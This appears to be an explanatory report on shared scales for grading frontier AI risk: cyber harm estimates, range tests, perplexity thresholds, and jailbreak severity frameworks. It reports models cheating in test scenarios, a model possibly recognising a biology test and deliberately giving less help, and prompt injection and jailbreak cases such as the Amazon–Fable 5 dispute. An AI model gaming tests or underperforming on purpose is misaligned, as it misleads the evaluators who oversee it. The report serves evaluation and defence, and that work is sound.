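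Whether a level can fall depends on what it measures. Caputo and colleagues allow a system to move into a lower tier because of its safeguards. A capability level doesn't take safeguards into account, but it could still fall if better tests showed that the first assessors had overestimated the model. The designer could require stronger evidence for lowering a level than for raising it, which would discourage developers from repeating tests until they got a convenient result.

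The designer must also choose the period over which assessors count harm. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning but could leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A scale could count harm over one year for cyberattacks and five for biology, provided the period was published with the level.

### How much evidence to publish

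If a developer publishes only a level, outsiders have to take it on trust. Publishing every test result would let them check the level, but it could also show attackers where a model is most useful or let later models train on the answers. A workable minimum would be to publish the version tested, the baseline, the testers' time and tools, the safeguards in place, and the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues want developers to fix the testing budget in advance and report results as ranges, so that a lucky run doesn't look like a precise measurement.

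Auditors or regulators could see the rest in confidence. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to explain the reasoning behind their risk estimates, and that separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack. An assessor who estimates only the chance of obtaining a germ, for instance, cannot easily adjust the final figure to get a model released. This takes time and depends on finding enough qualified people outside the company.

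### How the main proposals combine the choices

The table compares the two proposals above with the practice the Frontier Model Forum found among its members and with Anterola and colleagues' method. The four differ least on whether a level should lead to action, and the choice of baseline is the least settled.

| Choice | Caputo and colleagues | Koessler and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Anterola and colleagues |
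|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What to grade** | Expected harm; scenarios, then capabilities, where numbers fail | Capability, with thresholds informed by limits on risk | Capability first, then the risk left after safeguards | Capability for cyber, informed by expected harm; pace of progress for automated AI research |
| **Overall or separate** | Separate estimates, in a common unit where possible | Separate limits by type of risk, which can share a unit | Separate by risk | Separate by risk |
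| **Steps** | Four as an illustration; no fixed multiple | One threshold or several | Two thresholds in sequence; details vary by company | Several for cyber, at changes in kind |
| **Baseline** | Current threats, updated over time | Left open, but must be defined | Left open; members differ | A world without AI for misuse |
| **Consequences** | Safeguards planned in advance for each tier | Capability thresholds trigger safeguards; risk thresholds inform decisions | More assessment and safeguards, then limits on training or release if needed | Stronger safeguards, but no automatic decision on release |
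| **Timing** | From before training until after release; safeguards can lower the tier | Before major training and release decisions | Before release or further training | Applies to trained and released models |
| **Evidence** | Reporting or outside audits | Detailed reasoning for regulators | Enough about safeguards, publicly or privately, to compare developers | Fixed test conditions, results as ranges, and audits of safeguards |

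## Can one measure be applied to every developer's models?

A common scale needs a measurement that means the same thing whoever built the model. Anterola and colleagues looked for one in each of the three areas that the leading developers track. For cyber risk they settled on a hacking test, and for automated AI research they settled on a measure of how fast a company's models improve. They found no usable measure for biological weapons.

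### Counting the harm from cyberattacks

The method's six steps come from an earlier paper by Murray and colleagues. Analysts list the ways an attack could happen, model each one, and estimate the harm without AI. They then choose a test that indicates how much an AI model could help, convert the test score into changes in the risk model, and add up the results.

For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten routes of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled fraudsters to states. The harm from each route is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Phishing, or tricking people into handing over their passwords, accounts for 80 million attempts a year. One in ten succeeds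 and costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. Criminals also make 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies, and half succeed at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

Anterola and colleagues then estimate how much Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add to this baseline if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. Phishers would make 16 million extra attempts and succeed in 12 per cent of them, adding $19.2 billion. Ransomware gangs would make 5,000 extra attempts on large companies and succeed in 60 per cent, adding $12 billion. The ten routes together would add $67.9 billion a year.

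These sums include only the extra attempts, so they leave out any effect the model has on attacks that would have happened anyway. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts to 12 per cent, it would add $35.2 billion through phishing instead of $19.2 billion.

The last step multiplies the added harm on each route by a figure for the release condition.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
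|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with extra safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers depends on the attacker. A petty fraudster would rarely pass an identity check, but a state could set up a front company to pass one.

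Anterola and colleagues chose most of these values themselves. They set the baseline attempts, success rates and costs so that the ten routes would add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the multipliers. They took the 60 per cent for ransomware from a test on a simulated network, where success may be easier or harder than against a real company. When they estimated the same chance by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4 per cent. They disclose all this and warn against using the figures to decide on a release.

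They also leave out how AI helps defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from low-skilled attackers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the $1 billion they borrow from California's law as a rough benchmark. Even with the lowest estimate of global cybercrime, public access to Mythos Preview would add $13.6 billion in harm, which is also above the benchmark. They regard this as their only firm conclusion from the dollar figures.

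This dollar estimate is of limited use for grading models. By the same method, GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion in harm, and a model that never completed the network test would still add $49.9 billion. The totals are close because most of the harm comes from phishing and similar crimes, for which Anterola and colleagues use the same values whatever the model's test score. A scale based on these totals would put a model that is weak at hacking at nearly the same level as one that is strong at it.

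The calculation is more helpful for judging safeguards. To bring Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have with a public release. An auditor could check this by measuring how often impostors pass the vetting, how often jailbreaks work and how often thieves take over customers' accounts. The target depends on the estimate of global cybercrime and could be anywhere from a few tenths of a per cent to a few per cent.

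### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The network test is a cyber range built by Folkerts and colleagues, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company's network. Anterola and colleagues prefer it to other hacking tests because it covers a whole attack and frontier models had not yet mastered it. On Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, the best models already score about 93 per cent.

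The table shows the results they collected. The last column is an exact 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the completions, or the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
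| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt and the other models had 100 million, so its row is not strictly comparable with theirs. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Fixing the budget makes scores comparable between developers, but a criminal or a government may use more tokens than the testers did, and a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion.

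Ten attempts also leave a lot to chance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, first reported 3 completions in 10 for Mythos Preview and later 6 in 10. The same underlying success rate could produce both results. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete three or fewer runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's own report on the model. If another team got 3 in 10, its confidence interval would be 7 to 65 per cent, which overlaps almost entirely with OpenAI's.

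The average of 22 steps for Mythos Preview probably comes from the earlier result, in which three of the ten runs were complete. That average implies 220 steps in total. Six complete runs would account for 192 of them, leaving the other four runs with an average of only seven, well below Claude Opus 4.5's result. With three complete runs, the other seven would have averaged about 18, which is more plausible.

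### A floor that one success can trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of common floors for cyber risk, the lowest of which uses the 32-step range. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's completion rate was "distinguishable from zero". Every model would be tested with the same harness, 100 million tokens per attempt, and a number of attempts fixed in advance. They require the lower end of the exact confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run does not decide the outcome.

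However, one lucky run is enough to meet this condition. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the true rate were zero, a completion could never occur, so a single completion always puts the lower end above zero. With one completion in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. The condition is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion.

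The chance of triggering the floor depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of triggering it in 10 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. A developer that wants to stay below the floor therefore has an incentive to ask for as few attempts as possible.

A result of no completions is also weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 31 per cent. A model that succeeds one time in five, as GPT-5.5 did in OpenAI's test, would fail all 10 about 11 per cent of the time. Anterola and colleagues list three of the models without completions as having success rates below 5 per cent, but 10 or 15 attempts are too few to show this. To bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 5 per cent, testers would need 72 attempts with no completions,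 which could take up to 7.2 billion tokens.

An assessor could fix both problems by choosing a success rate that matters, such as 5 per cent, and requiring enough attempts to show that the model is below it. Anterola and colleagues avoid setting a rate because somebody would have to defend it, whereas the step from no completions to some is harder to dispute. But choosing the number of attempts has much the same effect as choosing a rate, and is less visible.

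Even with these faults, the proposed floor would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to respond in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", added safeguards and limited some access to vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the range, but the company's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The floor doesn't depend on the dollar estimates, which Anterola and colleagues use to explain why a complete attack matters and which releases deserve scrutiny.

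The lowest floor can't distinguish between models that have crossed it, and models as strong as Astra would almost certainly cross it. For the higher floors, Anterola and colleagues consider whether a model can find flaws without human help and break into hardened targets. They would track flaw-finding partly with CyberGym, the benchmark of 1,507 real flaws. They haven't set a trigger for either ability, so their method can't yet separate "High" from "Critical".

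### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same steps to biological weapons, but measure harm in deaths and injuries instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading detection. They calculate the attack's chance of success by multiplying together the chance of success at each stage, given success at all earlier stages.

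Multiplication makes the hardest stages decisive. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack properly and a 1 per cent chance of getting through all the laboratory and practical work. Its overall chance is 0.5 per cent. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would raise this to only 1 per cent. A model that raised the chance of completing the practical work to 10 per cent would raise it to 5 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

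Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can make an attack look harder than it is, because some stages have more than one route. If a group could obtain a material in two independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, its chance of succeeding in at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. The practical stages may also get easier as laboratories automate, so Anterola and colleagues treat the protection those stages offer as temporary.

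They give no estimate because they have nothing to check one against. An analyst who overestimates phishing can correct the figure using reports from victims. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that nobody has observed how often people attempt them or succeed, so experts can estimate each stage, but their estimates can't be checked.

The available tests don't fill the gap. Models already score about as high as possible on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, which covers only one part of the process, the best models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People write plans with and without a model's help, and experts score the plans. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of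 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the fall may be due to chance, and outsiders can't repeat the trials to check. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and deliberately given less help.

Anterola and colleagues instead propose a future floor. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainties. The floor would trigger if at least one in ten runs of the simulation showed the chance of a successful attack rising by more than a set factor, such as two, and if the help came at the practical stages. This is much more cautious than the cyber floor, since a developer would have to act on a one-in-ten possibility before anyone had seen a model do anything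 dangerous.

### Measuring the speed of progress

The worry about automated AI research is that models will speed up the development of more capable models until safeguards can't keep up. This risk has no single victim or route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure speed. They propose that a model crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

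The measure is derived from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months", and Anthropic's is two years' progress in one. A company moving at twice the normal rate gains 12 months of extra progress in a year. At five times the normal rate, it gains four extra months each month and reaches 12 in three months. Google's threshold, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit either.

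To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They compare two of a company's leading models, released at least three months apart:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C is a model's score, t is its release date, and r is the rate at which the company's scores rise over time. The threshold is crossed if r is at least five times r₀, the company's rate in a fixed past period. The period is fixed because a moving baseline could rise as the company's progress sped up, which would gradually allow more risk.

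On Anthropic's version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview scored 161. The models were 134 days apart, so the rate of progress was 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

This is the easiest of the three proposals to apply, since anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation. But it is lenient, because a company could progress at four times the old rate for a whole year without reaching its threshold. That company would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times as much as Anthropic's threshold requires. Mythos Preview's rate was already above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, though over less than half a year. A better rule might add up the extra progress over a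 year and trigger at 12 months, regardless of how the company achieved it.

The index can't show why progress sped up. The thresholds of all three companies concern acceleration caused by AI, but a company might also have bought more computing power or hired more researchers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress makes other dangers arrive sooner, whatever its cause. The index also detects acceleration late, because by the time a new model's score reveals it, that model is already available to speed up work on the next one. A company could also delay a public release to make its progress look slower, so an auditor would need to know when each model was ready for internal use.

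### Computing power and smaller skills

Some alternatives avoid estimates of harm. The simplest is the computing power used to train a model. The developer knows the figure in advance, and a unit of computing power is the same at every company.

However, a given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity, who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, a figure Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration, a model trained at a fixed compute limit after two years would be as capable as one trained with nine times that limit at the start. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model can do with more time on a task, which made such a difference on the cyber range. Training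 compute could help a regulator choose which models to test first, but a warning level would need further evidence.

Another option is to test for the smaller skills that a dangerous ability requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization draw up a shared list of these "precursory capabilities". Developers would use the list in place of their own thresholds, which Pistillo considers too loosely worded to compare. The Frontier Model Forum could start by finding agreement among its members. Developers would also write safety cases and use them to update their policies.

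The cyber range shows how such tests could give early warning of complete attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed 16 steps on average, up from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 three months earlier. Counting only completed attacks would have missed this progress, because no model finished the attack until April.

A model can have the smaller skills without having the larger ability, though. Models outscore experts on virology questions, but nobody has shown that they can guide a novice through a whole biological attack. A company that had to respond to every precursor might spend heavily on safeguards for a model that couldn't do much harm. The list would also need regular revision, since a model might find a method of attack that doesn't require one of the listed skills. Precursor tests seem best suited to early warnings like Google's alert thresholds, with a test of the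 whole task to confirm the level.

### One tester for every model

Even a shared test may give different results if each developer runs it on its own models. An outside organisation can avoid this by testing all the models in the same way. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, took this approach with its public Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of whether models cheat and whether attackers can manipulate them.

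Results differ widely between models. In 25 scenarios that tempt a model to cheat for a better score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 per cent of cases, the best result, and of an open Nvidia model in 94.3 per cent.

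A customer could use these results directly. A company that wants an AI assistant to read its incoming email, for example, should care a great deal about prompt injection. But most of the results concern how a model behaves and how easily people can misuse it, and are little help in judging how much damage it could do. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the group but may be its most dangerous hacker, and a weak model may cheat constantly and still be harmless. The tracker could supplement a capability level with evidence about safeguards, but it couldn't replace one.

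A public tracker also has to stay independent and hard to game. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 safety benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the rankings will start a "race to the top". Developers could raise their scores by making their models safer or by training them on scenarios that resemble the tests, and the scores alone wouldn't show which they had done.

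### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a much more general measure. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity:

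log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction would score 0. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent every time would score 0.69.

OpenAI published its own models' scores on a sample of its code that it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.80 improved sharply at mathematics and hacking, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further leaps between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

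That uncertainty is part of the case for perplexity. A benchmark tests only abilities that somebody thought to look for, and becomes useless once models get everything right. Perplexity keeps falling as models improve, and might give developers warning of a leap before they know which dangerous ability it will bring. The warning would be rough, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

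Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories because they train and test on different data. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after the initial training, above all the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small reductions near that limit may bring large gains in ability.

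Models are hard to compare partly because they divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and average a score of 0.8 per token, where lower is better, while another splits it into 200 tokens and averages 1.0. The second appears worse, but both total 200 over the whole passage. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, which would give these two models the same result.

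Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. According to thezvi, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This worked because Microsoft divides text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use the data. A common scale would require an independent body to keep a secret test set that no developer had trained on. The test set would also need a mix of material, since one made up of a single company's code could favour models trained mostly on code.

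The omission of later training is harder to fix. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A scale based on perplexity would have put the two models at about the same level, even though OpenAI started treating its models as "High" for biological risk between those releases.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much of models' progress is not reflected in their perplexity. Ivanov compared the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with the perplexity of the models they were built on. He corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall gained 13.3. About half of the progress (plausibly 35 to 75 per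 cent) would therefore have continued under a fixed limit on perplexity.

The result held whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code matters less than critics feared. It may not hold for the closed models of the leading companies, or once a limit is in force. Developers who could no longer lower their models' perplexity would put more effort into reasoning and other later training, so the limit might slow them by less than half. Some might also cheat. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other.

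OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes using perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI thinks the main condition for passing the first threshold should be that people can still monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

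Perplexity suits this more modest role better than it suits grading danger. Like any single overall level, the score can't show users what to guard against, but every developer could use it to know when to stop and check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki hasn't named a first limit or a date. OpenAI hasn't proposed a test for monitorability either, and without a common one each developer would decide for itself whether it had passed.

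## How does the shared scale for rating jailbreaks work?

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and they had no agreed measure of severity to settle the question. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released days earlier. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks because of the dispute, and afterwards rival developers began to build a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

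Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled sibling model. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. A letter that evening placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

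Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company describing the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Anthropic, which had watched a demonstration, said the technique found only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". But according to CyberScoop, Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities had alarmed the administration. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

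Both sides could have been right about the facts. Anthropic was judging the flaws the jailbreak had exposed so far, while officials may have worried about what else it could make possible. Outsiders had little reliable information, since the government gave no details and Anthropic had an interest in defending its product. Gleave describes this situation as typical in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Developers grade the jailbreaks researchers report, using opaque rubrics that differ between companies, and they alone decide when to update their safeguards.

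The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to work with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had set off the dispute, on a common severity score for jailbreaks and a shared playbook for responding to them.

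### The software score it imitates

Security teams already rate software flaws with a shared score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. A company with thousands of unrepaired flaws can use it to decide which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a standard score too, because developers will never get rid of them all and need to choose which to fix first.

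In CVSS version 3.1, which is still widely used, the basic score is the sum of two parts:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, or whether an attacker could read data, change it, or put it out of use. Each is 0 for no loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four letters measure how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be (V), how complex the attack is (K), what privileges it needs (P), and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file (U). Assessors round the total up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. (They use a slightly different formula if the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software.)

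A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take complete control of a computer, without a password or any help from the victim, has an impact of 5.9 and an exploitability of 3.9. It scores 9.8, which is "Critical". If the attacker needed local access first, V would fall from 0.85 to 0.55 and the score to 8.4, which is "High". A flaw with zero impact scores zero, however easy it is to exploit.

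A flaw's basic CVSS score does not change as the threat from it changes. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, left a vast number of servers open to takeover in December 2021, and its score is still 10.0, as it was then. Users can adjust a score for their own systems and for whether criminals have a working exploit, but CVSS doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Security specialists therefore added other tools, including the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.

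### Anthropic's July draft

On 2 July Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and invited criticism from industry, academics and governments. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
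- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0.

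Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could greatly help professional hackers but be too fiddly for most of them to use.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: None or "Informational" (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the last. Adding points can achieve this if each point multiplies the danger. If every point tripled it, for example, a jailbreak with five points would be 3⁵, or 243, times as dangerous as one with none. Anthropic offers no evidence that each point multiplies the danger by the same factor, and describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit".

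A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should score zero overall, but under a sum of this kind it could still get points for being public and easy to use. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0, much as a flaw with no impact scores zero under CVSS.

Adding points also lets very different jailbreaks receive the same level. One that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might let an expert find a single devastating flaw, while the second offers modest help with several minor attacks. To address this, Anthropic lets assessors raise the level if they think the score is too low for the danger. Examples include a jailbreak that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, one that the developer can't fix soon, and one that becomes much worse in combination with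 others. Assessors may never lower the level below the calculated one, so a developer can't reduce an embarrassing result at the end, though it could still score the axes leniently.

If other widely available models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the June demonstration, the Amazon jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The scale reflects the view, already held by one party to the dispute, that a jailbreak matters only for what it adds to existing tools. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that defenders also need to find flaws, so blocking a model from finding flaws that other models can find mostly hinders people who want to fix them.

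Officials could reply that a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can do. A researcher who stops after finding three minor flaws doesn't know whether the same jailbreak would have exposed a serious one. Measured capability gain therefore depends on elicitation, as a model's own grade does, so a hurried investigation will tend to produce a low level.

### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

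The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but says it could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum's framework also covers only cybersecurity. It scores each of four components from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easily attackers could find and use it).

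| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker gains** | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope, grouped as severity |
| **How easily attackers can use it** | Ease of weaponisation and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery, grouped as likelihood |
| **Top score for capability gain** | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: about as capable as a model with no safeguards |
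| **Lowest score for breadth or scope** | Works on one vulnerability | Works on one action or target and can't be adapted |
| **Lowest score for discovery** | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Takes costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| **Zero capability gain** | CJS-0, and scoring stops | Developers handle it under their usual policies and software ratings |
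| **Final rating** | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Capability gain matters more in the Forum's version. According to Tom's Hardware, it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should stop a jailbreak that adds little capability from reaching a high level just because it is famous and easy to use. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari, in *Explained*, mentions an equivalent of Anthropic's rule that assessors may raise a level but not lower it.

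The new top score for capability gain could make levels harder to compare. If "a model with no safeguards" means the same model with its safeguards removed, then a 3 means that the safeguards have failed completely, but doesn't measure how dangerous the result is. Complete jailbreaks of Astra and of a model slightly better than the public tools could both score 3. Under Anthropic's wording, only the Astra jailbreak would clearly deserve the top score, because the standard is the work of a human expert.

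The change to ease of discovery looks like an improvement. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak's level could depend on whether the person who found it kept it secret. The Forum's lowest score depends instead on what an attacker would need to spend or have access to, which other testers can at least try to measure.

Kumari reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 on various jailbreaks and accept public comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then.

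### What developers can compare

A developer that receives a report of a "High" jailbreak could ask for the four scores behind the rating. If the developer and the researcher disagree about the level, they can see whether they differ on the size of the gain, the range of attacks or the effort involved, and test that point. The June dispute might have centred on whether other models could find the same flaws in the same software, which somebody could have checked in a few days.

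Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about jailbreaks, as its *Progress Update* describes, and a common rating would help them decide which reports to read first. But each level applies to a technique used on a particular model, so members could not simply copy one another's levels. Each company has to score the technique again on its own models, because it may unlock expert hacking in one company's model and nothing new in another's.

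An older score, from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, treats a technique's reach across companies as part of its severity:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors affected, BM the share of models, RT the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to, and FD the quality of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output of 80 per cent quality, for a score of 6.95. The formula leaves out what attackers could already do. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every model could score 10 even if it revealed only what anyone could find with a search engine, whereas the Forum would give it zero for capability gain. The 0DIN score is better for showing that a whole industry shares a weakness, while the Forum's is better for deciding whether the weakness helps attackers.

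Testers can already measure some of what goes into the Forum's score. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak for four models under identical conditions. An attack that drew harmful information from xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. The testers found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. A more skilled team might spend less, but costs measured in the same way would be a much firmer basis for scoring ease of discovery than an assessor's impression.

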